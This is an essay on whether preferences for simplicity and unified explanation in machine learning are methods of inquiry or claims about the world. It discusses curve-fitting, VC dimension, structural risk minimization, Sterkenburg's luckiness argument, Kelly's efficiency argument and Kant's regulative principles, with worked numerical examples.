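# Simplicity and Unity in Machine Learning: Method of Inquiry or Claim About the World

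## What it means for simplicity to be a method or a claim about the world

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, a simpler hypothesis is better than a more complicated one. Scientists have appealed to it for centuries, and so do people who build learning systems, which are programs that extract a general rule from examples. A related preference is for unified explanations, in which one law or cause accounts for many different phenomena. Neither preference has an obvious justification. A person may favour simple explanations because they believe the world is simple, or only because they believe that looking for simple explanations is a good way to work. These two beliefs are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

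The standard illustration is curve-fitting. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, describes an experimenter who heats a sealed pot of gas to several temperatures, plots pressure against temperature, and has to decide which curve gives the general relationship. Suppose there are three readings and, in convenient units, they fall at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The straight line y = x passes through all of them. So does the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at each of the three temperatures. At temperature 4 the line predicts a pressure of 4 and the curve predicts 10. Multiplying the product by a constant c changes the curve's prediction to 4 + 6c, which can be any number. The three readings alone therefore do not determine the pressure at temperature 4, and an experimenter who predicts 4 has preferred one curve to infinitely many others that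 fit just as well. Sober notes that scientists sometimes go further and reject a very bumpy curve that fits perfectly for a smoother one that fits a little less well.

Learning systems face the same problem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, uses the example of an underwater camera that counts the seabass passing through a river. Software reduces each picture to two numbers, the relative size of the main object and the average brightness, so every picture is a point in a square. A hypothesis is a function from inputs to outputs, which here divides the square into regions marked "seabass" and "something else". Many hypotheses give the same labels to every picture a person has already labelled but different labels to the next one.

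A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some of these hypotheses over others that fit equally well, or rule some out from the start. The designer rules hypotheses out by fixing the hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses the method can choose from. If the class contains only straight cuts, the method cannot choose a wiggly one. The designer can instead rank hypotheses by keeping a wide class, say all polynomial curves, and adding a penalty that grows with the degree of the polynomial. A wiggly curve then wins only if it lowers the training error (the share of mistakes on the training data) by enough to outweigh its larger penalty. Evidence can overturn this ranking, but it cannot make the method choose a hypothesis that the designer left out of the class.

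A learner needs some inductive bias. Sterkenburg supports this with a "no free lunch" theorem, by which, if there are infinitely many possible inputs, no method can guarantee that a number of examples fixed in advance will bring it close to the best of all conceivable hypotheses, whatever the source of the data. The theorem does not by itself support a bias towards simplicity. For example, one learner that Sterkenburg borrows from a textbook memorizes its training examples and answers 0 to everything else. It also has an inductive bias, but it would be a poor choice for counting fish.

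### Four readings of the preference

There are four ways to explain the experimenter's preference for the straight line. On the ontological reading, the experimenter is right to favour it only if the subject, here the behaviour of gases, really is simple. Newton gave a reason of this kind when he wrote that "Nature is pleased with simplicity". On the methodological reading, favouring simple hypotheses helps inquiry succeed even if the subject is not simple. On the pragmatic reading, which is weaker than both, people prefer simple hypotheses only because they are easier to remember and calculate with. On the local-facts reading, "simple" is shorthand for particular things the experimenter knows about gases, gauges and stoves, and those facts justify the choice.

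Sterkenburg applies the contrast between the ontological and the methodological reading to machine learning, and credits it to the second chapter of Sober's *Reconstructing the Past* (1988). Sober himself held that a scientist's appeal to simplicity always rests on substantive assumptions about the world and is "a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory", so he did not adopt the methodological reading. Norton quotes that line and builds on it in *Simplicity as a Surrogate* (2021). The local-facts reading resembles the ontological one in that both base the preference for simplicity on how things are. But the ontological reading claims that the domain is simple, while the local-facts reading relies on facts that may have nothing to do with simplicity in general. In the next problem, a different fact may favour the more complicated hypothesis.

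The border between pragmatic and methodological uses of simplicity is harder to draw, and Norton and Sterkenburg disagree about where it lies. Norton's example is Edwin Hubble's 1929 proposal that distant galaxies recede at a speed proportional to their distance. Hubble could have fitted a tenth-order polynomial instead of a straight line. But such a polynomial can fit a large range of data, so it might have taken many more observations to show that it was wrong than to show that a straight line was. Norton concludes that trying the simple hypothesis first is good advice even if simple hypotheses are no more likely to be true. He classes this use of simplicity as merely pragmatic because it gives no reason to think the simple hypothesis true. Sterkenburg agrees that such cases are partly pragmatic, but distinguishes them from convenience because they serve an aim of inquiry. In machine learning,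 that aim is a low true error (the probability of a mistake on new data from the same source). Sterkenburg's distinction seems more useful here, because Hubble's choice helped astronomers find out whether they were wrong, which a formula that is merely easy to memorize does not do.

Purely pragmatic uses of simplicity may be rare. Norton considers the Moody chart, which engineers use to look up the friction of fluids in pipes. They use it to predict what will happen in pipes they have not yet built, so the chart has to be accurate for those pipes and not just a convenient summary of past experiments.

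### A test for telling method from ontology

The methodological and ontological readings differ on whether a preference for simplicity would still help if the domain were not simple. A small calculation shows that it can. An experimenter has one noisy pressure reading from each of two pots of gas. The noise has standard deviation s, and the true pressures differ by an amount d. Reporting each pot's own reading gives an expected squared error of s². Reporting the average of the two readings for both pots cuts the contribution of noise to s²/2 but puts each estimate off by d/2, which adds d²/4. The average is therefore the better estimate whenever d is less than about 1.4 times s, even if the experimenter knows that the simpler hypothesis, that the pots are alike, is false.

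With eight readings from each pot, averaging across the pots reduces the expected squared error only if d is below half of s. If d is three times s, averaging is worse even with one reading from each pot, giving an expected squared error of 2.75s² against s² without averaging. A defender of the ontological reading can fairly reply that averaging worked because of a fact about the pots, namely that they were not very different. The methodological answer is that a sensible rule adapts, assuming little structure while data are scarce and allowing more as they accumulate. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald to this effect. A strategy such as "choose simple models at small sample sizes" cannot be true or false, only "clever" or "stupid". Still, the experimenter does not normally know d. The hard question, which the calculation with the pots does not settle, is whether a rule of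 this kind can come with a guarantee that does not implicitly assume a small d.

Sterkenburg's test is whether a preference for simplicity has a benefit that a learner can claim without first assuming that the domain is simple. The preference does better in some domains than in others, but he does not require it to do equally well in all of them.

### The world and the trained system

Sterkenburg discusses the domain, the part of the world that produces the data. In machine learning, an ontological claim can also be about the trained system. For example, whether a neural network has learned one simple procedure or many special cases is a question about the system, and the answer does not follow from facts about the domain.

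A system can be simple when its domain is not, and vice versa. If the fish counter is restricted to straight cuts, training will produce a straight cut, however complicated the facts about fish, light and river water are. If a gas obeyed y = x exactly, a system could store ten thousand temperatures with their pressures and answer each query with the pressure stored for the nearest temperature. Its predictions would stay close to the line, but a description of how it works would run to ten thousand entries. Good predictions in a simple domain are therefore weak evidence of a simple mechanism.

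One person can also consistently give different answers about the world and about trained networks. An engineer might hold that favouring simple hypotheses about the world is only a sound method, not a claim that the world is simple, and still believe that the usual training procedures produce networks that are simple inside. That belief is an empirical claim about networks, which no argument for simplicity as a method establishes.

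### Simplicity and unity

Simplicity here means having few parts or a short description, and these can conflict. Astronomers postulated Neptune before anyone could observe it directly, to explain disturbances in the orbits of other planets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, the extra planet let them avoid complicating the laws of celestial mechanics. Adding the planet gave the theory one more object but kept it shorter.

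Unity, by contrast, means that one hypothesis, law or disposition (a system's stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations) covers many cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists unification as a theoretical virtue separate from the various ways of postulating fewer things. It also recounts a disagreement in which simplicity and unity supported different theories. Galileo thought Copernicus's theory of planetary motion simpler than Kepler's because it used only perfect circles, and a circle is a simpler figure than an ellipse. Kepler answered that with ellipses he needed far fewer orbits and could bring all the planets under three laws.

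A more unified theory can also need more parts. Psychological egoism is the theory that all of a person's ultimate motives aim at some benefit to the self. It is more unified than its rival, which allows altruistic motives as well. But Sober points out that to explain why people help others, the egoist has to credit them with a belief the rival theory doesn't need, that helping will benefit the helper. So egoism is simpler if we count ultimate motives but more complicated if we count beliefs.

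The same distinction applies to trained systems. Suppose a system declines a dangerous request in English, in French and inside a computer program. It may have one disposition to refuse, or three habits it learned separately in training. Each habit could be very simple without the three being unified. Whether the system has one disposition or three habits affects what it will do with a request in Welsh. Kant treated the search for unity as a rule for how to reason, and a researcher can likewise look for unity in a trained system without assuming it exists.

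### The choice of language

All of this assumes that one can tell which of two hypotheses is simpler. For single hypotheses, the answer depends on the language used to state them. Sober illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are green until 2050 and blue after that". But a language could lack "green" and "blue" and instead have "grue", for things that are green before 2050 or blue after it, and "bleen", for things that are blue before 2050 or green after it. In that language, the second hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue", and the first becomes "all emeralds are grue until 2050 and bleen after that". This reverses their ranking both by description length (the number of symbols a hypothesis takes in a chosen language) and by the number of changes each postulates, although the content of both hypotheses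 is unchanged.

The same trick works on the pot of gas. Define a new pressure scale z by subtracting (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) from y. On the new scale the bumpy curve becomes the straight line z = x, and the old straight line becomes bumpy. z may be a perverse quantity to measure, but that objection relies on facts about what is natural for gases and gauges, not on the length of a formula.

The problem has arisen naturally in physics. In 1919 general relativity was notorious for its difficulty, and the astronomer George Ellery Hale feared he would never understand it. Norton recounts that by 1973 the standard textbook could describe general relativity as having the simplest geometric foundation of any physical theory, provided the theory is stated in geometric language without coordinates.

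Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a hypothesis, reduces how much simplicity depends on the choice of language but doesn't eliminate the dependence. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes every such length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between them. This amount hardly matters for extremely long hypotheses, but it may well exceed the difference between two hypotheses of ordinary length, so switching languages can still change which one is simpler. A claim that the world or a trained network is simple is therefore incomplete until its author names a language and gives some reason for choosing it.

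Counting adjustable parameters is no better as a measure of simplicity. The sine waves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α. Suppose a wave labels a point positive if it is above zero there and negative otherwise, and the points are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The wave gives these points any desired labels if α is 2π times a binary fraction whose digits are the labels in order, with 0 for positive and 1 for negative, followed by a final 1. This works because doubling x shifts the digits one place to the left, and the first digit after the binary point determines the wave's sign. For the labels positive, negative, negative, positive, the fraction is 0.01101, or 0.40625 in decimal, and the wave has the right sign at all four points. The same method works for any labelling of any number of such points, so a single parameter can hold an unlimited amount of information.

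Sterkenburg's claim that a sine wave can separate any finite set of labelled points is slightly too strong, since no choice of α makes 1, 2 and 4 positive and 3 negative. But for any number of points, however large, there is some set of that size on which the family can produce every labelling. This is enough to refute the idea that few parameters mean little flexibility. Sterkenburg avoids the problem by measuring the capacity of a whole hypothesis class, which is how many different labellings of data it can fit, instead of ranking single hypotheses. Capacity does not change when the encoding changes.

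## Simplicity as a method: the argument from learning theory

The strongest case for the methodological reading is an argument about capacity from statistical learning theory, a branch of mathematics that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded around 1970. They wanted to know how well a learning method will do on new data from an unknown source. Sterkenburg argues from their theorems that a preference for simplicity helps even if the domain is not simple. He defends the choice of a simple hypothesis class in an earlier paper, and in a 2026 preprint he extends the defence to regularization, the practice of accepting a worse fit to the training data in exchange for greater simplicity.

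### From training error to true error

Suppose the designer of the fish counter has 10,000 labelled pictures, and a hypothesis gets 800 of them wrong. Its training error is 8%, but nobody can find its true error by counting, because it depends on pictures the camera has not yet taken.

To connect the two, the theory assumes that all pictures, old and new, come independently from one fixed source. The source can be almost anything, as long as it stays the same. It can even be noisy, so that two pictures with the same size and brightness show a seabass one day and a log the next. But ten pictures of one fish taken a second apart would not be independent, and a flood that turned the river brown would change the source. The whole argument depends on this assumption, and statisticians disagree about how often it is realistic.

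If the designer fixes a single hypothesis before looking at the pictures, this assumption is enough for the hypothesis's training error to approach its true error as pictures accumulate, by the law of large numbers. With 10,000 pictures, there is at least a 95% probability that the two errors differ by at most about 1.4 percentage points.

A learning method picks a hypothesis after looking at the data. If 1,024 hypotheses assign labels by tossing a coin and are tested on ten pictures, each has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Such a hypothesis has a training error of zero but a true error of about 50%. The law of large numbers holds for each hypothesis separately, but it does not guarantee that a hypothesis chosen for its low training error will have a similarly low true error.

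The designer needs a stronger property, uniform convergence. A hypothesis class has this property if, for any margin ε and small failure probability δ, enough examples ensure with probability at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis in the class simultaneously has a training error within ε of its true error. The number of examples needed may depend on ε, δ and the class, but not on the source of the data.

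Uniform convergence justifies the most basic learning method, empirical risk minimization, which picks the hypothesis with the lowest training error. Suppose ε is 5 percentage points and the best hypothesis in the class has a true error of 10%. Its training error is then at most 15%. The chosen hypothesis has a training error no higher than that, so its true error is at most 20%. In general, the true error of the chosen hypothesis is within 2ε of that of the best hypothesis in the class. Sterkenburg calls this a reliability guarantee. He distinguishes it from a "what you see is what you get" guarantee, which says that the training error of the chosen hypothesis is within ε of its true error. The second guarantee is useful even if every hypothesis in the class is bad, because the designer will probably learn this from the high training error.

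### VC dimension and the case for a simple class

Uniform convergence fails when a class is too flexible. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some hypothesis in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Straight cuts through the fish counter's square have a VC dimension of 3. Three pictures that do not lie on one line allow 2³ = 8 labellings, and for each labelling there is a straight cut that produces it. Any four pictures have at least one labelling that no straight cut produces. If the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, for example, no straight cut can separate the two ends of one diagonal from the two ends of the other. The class of all polynomial curves and the class of sine waves with a single parameter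 both shatter some set of every size, so both have an infinite VC dimension.

The theory's central result, which textbooks call its fundamental theorem, is that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. To see why an infinite VC dimension rules out uniform convergence, suppose the designer has m examples. The class shatters some set of 2m points, and the source might produce only points from that set, so the designer sees at most half of them. For every way of labelling the rest, the class contains a hypothesis that gives those labels and also fits the examples as well as any hypothesis can. A good fit therefore carries no information about the unseen points, however large m is. It is harder to prove that a finite VC dimension is sufficient, but the idea is that such a class can produce only a small fraction of the 2^m possible labellings of m points when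 m is large, so a good fit is unlikely to be due to chance.

The theorem also has a quantitative form. Apart from a constant, the margin ε is

√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

so for the same number of examples, a class with a lower VC dimension has a smaller margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

Sterkenburg argues from two premises that a designer should keep the hypothesis class simple, in the sense of a low VC dimension. The first is that the two guarantees require a simple class, which is one half of the fundamental theorem. The second is that a designer should aim to have both guarantees. Neither premise is about whether fish or rivers are simple. Engineers used to reason in much this way. When Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced convolutional networks for reading handwritten digits in 1989, they wrote that they had cut the number of free parameters partly because a lower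 VC dimension made correct generalization more likely.

The second premise is the weak one. Taken to the limit, the advice leads to a class with a single hypothesis, which has a VC dimension of zero and leaves nothing to learn. The reliability guarantee also compares the chosen hypothesis only with the best one in the class. If the best straight cut mislabels 30% of the pictures, a designer who uses straight cuts is guaranteed only an error rate not much above 30%. The designer's knowledge of fish is therefore usually a reason to choose a wider class, one that contains a good hypothesis, and the no-free-lunch theorems imply that no class is right for every source.

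The computer scientist Pedro Domingos raised this as an objection in 1999. The theorems apply to any small class, he argued, but a small class contains a hypothesis that fits only by luck, and the theory doesn't help us find such a class. Sterkenburg accepts this but replies that nobody starts an inquiry without beliefs, and that a theory of learning can still show how best to proceed from them. This seems right, but it makes the justification conditional. A designer who knows very little about the domain cannot honestly choose a small class, and so gets little from the argument.

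The 95% also applies to the procedure before the pictures arrive, not to any particular hypothesis it produces. If a hypothesis turns out to have a training error of 8%, it does not follow that its true error is near 8% with a probability of 95%. That conclusion needs an extra step, for example the argument that a designer who always acts as if training error and true error were close will go wrong at most 5% of the time. Sterkenburg mentions several such steps without defending any of them, and accepts that guarantees of this kind provide a justification.

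### Simple classes of complicated hypotheses

A class with a low VC dimension does not have to contain simple hypotheses. Two very wiggly curves form a class with a VC dimension of at most 1, which is lower than that of the straight cuts. In 1978, Judea Pearl proved that hypotheses from a class with short descriptions are more credible, but pointed out that any other class with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same result. Vapnik himself took Occam's razor to be about the number of parameters and suggested that learning theory should perhaps discard it. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni prefer to call VC dimension an alternative to simplicity.

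Sterkenburg thinks the word "simplicity" is still fair, because a class that can fit fewer patterns is simpler in an ordinary sense. But he accepts that this simplicity is a property of the class. The experimenter with the pot of gas wanted a reason to prefer one curve to another, and the core argument does not provide that reason.

In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues studied what they called Occam algorithms, using a framework known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. In this framework, the labels contain no noise and the true hypothesis belongs to the class. An Occam algorithm finds a hypothesis that fits every example and has a fairly short description. The limit on the description's length may grow with the number of examples, but it must grow more slowly.

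Suppose the algorithm returns a hypothesis of at most 100 bits that fits all m examples. There are fewer than 2^101 hypotheses that short. One whose true error is above 10% fits m independent examples with a probability below 0.9^m. The chance that any of these bad hypotheses fits all the examples is therefore below 2^101 × 0.9^m, which drops under 5% at 693 examples. With that many examples, the hypothesis the algorithm returns will probably have a true error of at most 10%.

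The calculation uses the 100 bits only to count hypotheses, so it would give the same result for any other 2^101 hypotheses, including very long ones, chosen before anyone saw the data. In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann used this point to attack the argument. He described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that searches the same number of hypotheses but takes the most complicated ones, and argued that it needs no more examples than an Occam algorithm does. He also argued that an Occam algorithm works only under the hidden assumption that some short hypothesis is similar enough to the true one, since the designer does not know whether the true one is itself short.

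Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that many languages have no "most complicated" hypotheses to search. One can always lengthen a description without changing what it describes, so a search cannot start from the longest one and work down. They also reject the hidden assumption, because in the definition of an Occam algorithm the length limit is always at least the length of the true hypothesis. A designer who knows nothing about the true hypothesis can start with the shortest hypotheses and raise the limit until the true one is included.

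This rules out the Anti-Occam algorithm as a general method, but Herrmann's conclusion still stands. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree that Occam algorithms give no reason to think short hypotheses more likely to be true. They describe the value of these algorithms as pragmatic, and the philosophical remarks in the 1987 paper as "decorative prose" of the kind scientists add to technical work to interest outsiders. They also accept that description length is only one convenient measure, and that another measure with a lowest value could replace it. Any numbered list of hypotheses is a kind of language, in which the name of each hypothesis is its place on the list and earlier hypotheses have shorter names. The designer therefore needs some order of search, fixed before the data arrive.

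### Trading fit for simplicity

Structural risk minimization, another method of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, orders whole classes of hypotheses in this way. It also removes much of the need to choose one small class at the start.

Before seeing any data, the designer divides a large class into a sequence of smaller ones, each with a finite VC dimension. The sequence might be the polynomial curves of degree 1, then those of degree up to 2, and so on without end. The large class can have an infinite VC dimension. The designer also divides the permitted failure probability δ among the classes, giving each a share w. When the data arrive, the method adds a penalty to the training error of every hypothesis and picks the one with the lowest total. Apart from a constant, the penalty is

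√((d + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where d is the VC dimension of the class the hypothesis belongs to. If it belongs to several, the lowest penalty applies.

Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, each with an equal share of δ = 0.05, and 10,000 examples. Dividing δ equally adds ln 100, about 4.6, to the sum under the square root, as if every class had 4.6 extra dimensions. A hypothesis from class 25 then has a penalty of about 0.057, and one that appears only in class 100 has a penalty of about 0.104. If their training errors are 12% and 9%, the totals are 0.177 and 0.194, and the method picks the hypothesis from class 25 although it fits the training data less well. With 40,000 examples, both penalties halve, which weakens the preference for simplicity. If the training errors stay the same, the totals are about 0.149 and 0.142, and the method picks the hypothesis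 from class 100.

Sterkenburg's second argument has the same form as his first. A designer should aim to have the two guarantees, and having them for a complex class requires trading fit for simplicity. The guarantees are weaker than in the first argument because the margin now depends on the class that contains the best hypothesis, which the designer does not know.

Sterkenburg admits that he has not fully proved the first premise, but he does prove that empirical risk minimization cannot replace the penalized method when the large class has an infinite VC dimension. His proof uses 2m points that the class shatters and a reference hypothesis that a random third of the labels in the data contradict. In a sample of m examples, about 61% on average are points that occur only once. About a third of those have a wrong label, and a method that minimizes training error has to reproduce every one,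 since the class contains a hypothesis that does. He shows that more data do not remove the problem, because for any large enough m there is a source of this kind for which, with a probability above 1/45, the method's true error exceeds that of the reference hypothesis by at least 1/48, or about 2 percentage points.

But this rules out only one alternative. A method that neither minimizes training error nor penalizes complexity might have guarantees as good as those of structural risk minimization. Sterkenburg suggests that cross-validation, in which the designer repeatedly holds back part of the data to test hypotheses trained on the rest, may be such a method. If it is, he would make only the weaker claim that a designer must proceed as if trading fit for simplicity.

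### Luckiness

The example of the 100 classes also shows why regularization might be a good bet for a designer who has no opinion about whether the domain is simple. Without regularization, the designer minimizes training error over class 100, which contains all the others, and the margin is about 0.101 wherever the best hypothesis lies. With regularization, the margin depends on the first class in the sequence that contains the best hypothesis.

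| First class that contains the best hypothesis | Margin without regularization | Margin with regularization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 0.101 | 0.057 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| 75 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.104 |

If the best hypothesis lies in class 25, regularization cuts the margin by 44%. If it lies only in class 100, regularization increases the margin by about 2%. The margin increases only when the best hypothesis first appears in one of the last five classes. The designer therefore has much to gain from a lucky ordering and little to lose from an unlucky one. Sterkenburg calls this reasoning "luckiness", adapting a term from Grünwald.

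These margins leave out the constant, so they are useful for comparison but not for forecasting error. Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, use a version of the bound with its constants and an extra logarithmic factor. With that version, the margin is about 0.25 without regularization. With regularization, it is about 0.14 if the best hypothesis lies in class 25 and about 0.25 if it lies only in class 100. The pattern is the same, but the guarantee is twice the margin, so without regularization the designer knows only that the chosen hypothesis will be at most 50 percentage points worse than the best one, which would also be true of tossing a coin. The theory allows for the worst possible source, and in practice methods often need far fewer examples than it requires.

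This makes the unlucky case a bigger problem, because a designer who turned to regularization when the margin of 0.25 was useless gains nothing from learning that the new margin is hardly any worse. Sterkenburg answers with the "what you see is what you get" guarantee, which is sharper for classes early in the sequence. If the method picks a hypothesis from an early class, its training error is a good indication of its true error, whether that error is low or high. If the method picks from a late class, that alone suggests that the designer chose a poor sequence. In both cases the designer learns something about whether to proceed or start over.

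This is a good answer, but starting over is harder than it sounds, because the guarantees hold only for classes that the designer fixed before seeing the data. If the designer rearranges the classes after a disappointing result and reruns the method on the same 10,000 pictures, the guarantees no longer apply. The second attempt needs new pictures or a bound that accounts for the first.

### Whether the argument is circular

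A critic can reply that regularization did well in the example because the best hypothesis was in class 25, meaning that the domain was simple by the designer's own ordering. On this view, the argument assumes what it set out to avoid, and simplicity is a claim about the world or, as Norton would put it, a surrogate for particular facts about the domain.

Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues give the objection a mathematical form. They compare a simple and a complex class of hypotheses, neither of which contains the other. In their "simple world", a hypothesis from the simple class generates the data, with a little noise; in their "complex world", a hypothesis from the complex class does. The method succeeds if it picks a hypothesis from the right class. S and C are the margins of the simple and the complex class, and D is the difference in expected error between the best hypotheses in the two.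 Without regularization, the method succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ in both worlds if S + C < D. With regularization, the condition becomes 2S < D in the simple world and 2C < D in the complex one. Since C is larger than S, regularization makes the condition easier to meet in the simple world and harder in the complex one.

The difference can be large. Suppose the VC dimensions are 5 and 50, errors run from 0 to 1, D is 0.2 and δ is 0.05. By the paper's formula, about 18,200 examples are enough in either world without regularization. With regularization, about 4,800 are enough in the simple world, but the complex one takes about 42,700. The paper concludes that a preference for simplicity can hamper learning as well as help it.

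Sterkenburg agrees that the bounds depend on how well the classes match the domain, but doubts that regularization "provably slows down" learning in the complex world. The bounds give a sufficient number of examples, and a method may succeed with fewer. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but expect lower bounds would not change their conclusion.

A stronger reply, which follows from the same margins, is that a designer can predict well without picking the right class. In the complex world, the chosen hypothesis has an expected error within 2C of the best one whether or not the designer regularizes. In the simple world, regularization improves the guarantee from S + C to 2S. So a designer who only wants accurate predictions gets a better guarantee in the simple world by regularizing, and keeps the same guarantee in the complex one. The drawback that Bargagli Stoffi and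 colleagues found matters to a scientist who wants to know which kind of process produced the data, but it hardly matters for a fish counter.

Sterkenburg's own answer to the circularity charge is luckiness. It is enough that the designer gains a lot if the best hypothesis comes early in the sequence and loses little if it does not. The designer therefore does not have to assume that the domain is simple, just as someone can buy cheap insurance without predicting a fire.

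He concedes that the guarantees are relative to the classes the designer chose, their order, and their shares of δ, and that the theory does not show which choice is best. He also concedes that an "ontic" element remains, because the reliability guarantee is stronger when the sequence of classes fits the domain. He makes no claim about some neural network techniques, such as stopping training early, or about very large networks that generalize well without any explicit penalty.

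The method's preference among hypotheses depends on how the designer orders the classes. Suppose the experimenter with the pot of gas had decided in advance to put the bumpy curve in a class of its own, ahead of the straight lines. The guarantees would be just as valid, and structural risk minimization would favour that curve whenever it fitted as well as the best line. Sterkenburg says that no absolute advice follows from the theory, not even to prefer a linear to a quadratic hypothesis when they fit equally well. The theory supports the more abstract advice that the designer should commit to an order and demand a better fit from hypotheses that appear only in the more flexible classes.

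Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober noticed a related puzzle about another statistical method in 1994. After seeing the readings, the experimenter could always define a class containing only a curve that fits them perfectly, and the penalty on that curve would be small. Sterkenburg answers that the guarantees apply only to classes chosen before seeing the data. Before the readings came in, no one could have guaranteed that this curve would fit them.

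The argument only partly meets his own test, that the learner can claim the benefit without first assuming that the domain is simple. Without that assumption, the learner can still count on an unlucky ordering doing little harm and on getting an early warning that the ordering was bad. It can also hope for a large gain, but to expect one it needs some reason to think that the ordering suits the domain. The argument therefore justifies regularizing as a policy, but it doesn't explain why regularization succeeds in a given domain, which depends on facts about that domain.

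### Strategy and truth

Grünwald says a strategy is "clever" or "stupid" rather than true or false, and he makes the stronger claim that preferring simple hypotheses is clever even when the process behind the data is highly complex. One theorem supports him. If the sequence of hypothesis classes eventually comes arbitrarily close to every possible hypothesis, the true error of structural risk minimization approaches the lowest possible value as data accumulate without limit, whatever the source of the data and however the designer arranged the classes. Empirical risk minimization over all hypotheses can fail to approach that value when the inputs vary continuously.

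Sterkenburg regards this property as too weak to provide the justification, because it sets no limit on how long convergence takes. If the possible inputs can be listed one by one, even a learner that merely memorizes its examples has the property. He therefore relies on guarantees for a sample of a given size.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly has a different argument for simplicity as a strategy. Suppose an experimenter's instruments improve over the years, and each improvement may reveal a new bend in a curve. The experimenter can discover a bend but can never establish that no more will appear. Someone who assumes only the bends seen so far changes their mind once for each new bend. Someone who guesses a bend in advance may give up the guess when no bend appears, then have to return to it when one does, changing their mind twice instead of once. Preferring the simpler curve therefore keeps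 the inquirer on what Kelly calls "the straightest possible path to the truth", without assuming that the truth is simple or even that it is close.

Kelly rejects the arguments from learning theory for reasons that Sterkenburg sets out and partly accepts. Kelly argues that Occam's razor should help scientists choose the true theory, whereas a low true error concerns only passive prediction. People also act on what they learn. If wardens opened a fish ladder because of the seabass count, they would change the mix of fish in the river, and guarantees based on the old mix would no longer apply. Kelly also objects that the case against overfitting depends on noise in the data.

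He overstates the point about noise, since the calculation with 693 examples used noiseless labels. The theory does require random sampling, which limits it more than its use of pressure curves as an illustration suggests. The experimenter with the pot of gas set the stove to 1, 2 and 3 and then asked about 4, rather than drawing temperatures at random from a fixed source. Sterkenburg's guarantees therefore do not cover that prediction. Kelly's argument does apply to the choice of a straight line, but it gives no estimate of how wrong the line may be at temperature 4, or of how many readings it will take to find out.

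## Unified explanation as a guide to inquiry

The argument from learning theory concerns the capacity of hypothesis classes and gives no reason to look for one law behind many different phenomena. Immanuel Kant gave the classic defence of that search as a method in the Appendix to the Transcendental Dialectic of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787). Much later, philosophers of science tried to say what unification adds to an explanation. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used a theorem from statistics to argue that unified hypotheses can predict better even when they are false.

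### Kant's regulative principles

In Kant's sense, a constitutive principle states what the objects of experience are like, for example that every event has a cause. A regulative principle is a rule for how to inquire that leaves open what the inquirer will find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant classed the maxim against multiplying principles unnecessarily as regulative.

Kant gives an example from psychology. People seem to have many mental powers, such as sensation, imagination, memory and wit, and he advises asking whether some of these are the same power working in different ways. Memory, for instance, might be imagination combined with consciousness. A psychologist who follows this advice aims at a single fundamental power without knowing that there is one. Kant compared such a goal to the point behind a mirror from which reflected light seems to come, which helps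 in tracing the rays even though nothing is there.

Kant paired the maxim of looking for unity with a maxim of looking for differences within every kind. If these maxims were claims about nature, a naturalist who stressed the unity of species and one who stressed their variety would be contradicting each other. He thought they usually just have different interests, and one researcher can follow both maxims.

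So far this is the methodological reading, but Kant also makes what sounds like a claim about the world. He calls the principle of unity transcendental, by which he means that it concerns the conditions under which knowledge of objects is possible. He says that a rule to seek unity makes sense only if we presuppose that the objects themselves have it. His reason is that if appearances varied so much that no two were alike, nobody could form a general concept, and without concepts there would be no experience to investigate.

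Kant's readers disagree about how to interpret the Appendix. Norman Kemp Smith, who translated the *Critique* into English, thought that it contradicts itself. Some interpreters treat the transcendental language as an overstatement and keep only the advice to proceed as if nature were unified. Others take that language literally. On their reading, an inquirer has to presuppose real unity in nature but can never say in advance how much there is or where. Michelle Grier argued in a 2001 book on Kant's theory of illusion that this presupposition is an illusion, though one that reason cannot do without.

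The argument from concepts seems to me too weak to establish the ontological reading. It shows at most that some things must resemble others, which would be true even of a world with ten thousand unrelated kinds of thing. Kant needs much more to show that the laws of nature form a single system.

Newton's argument for universal gravitation shows how the search for unity can work without such a presupposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his "moon test". The moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre and accelerates towards it at about 0.0027 metres per second squared. If the force weakens with the square of the distance, the moon would accelerate 60² = 3,600 times as fast at the Earth's surface, which is about 9.8 metres per second squared. Falling stones accelerate at the same rate, and Newton concluded that one force acts on both the stones and the moon.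 He justified this step with rules of method based on the claim that nature is simple. But the two numbers could have differed, and someone with no opinion about the simplicity of nature could have done the calculation to find out.

### Explanation as unification

Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. Before the kinetic theory of gases, the law relating a gas's pressure to its volume and the law relating its density to how fast it escapes through a small hole were separate facts. The kinetic theory derives both from the mechanics of molecules. The behaviour of molecules may be just as mysterious as the behaviour of gases was, but we now have fewer facts to accept without explanation.

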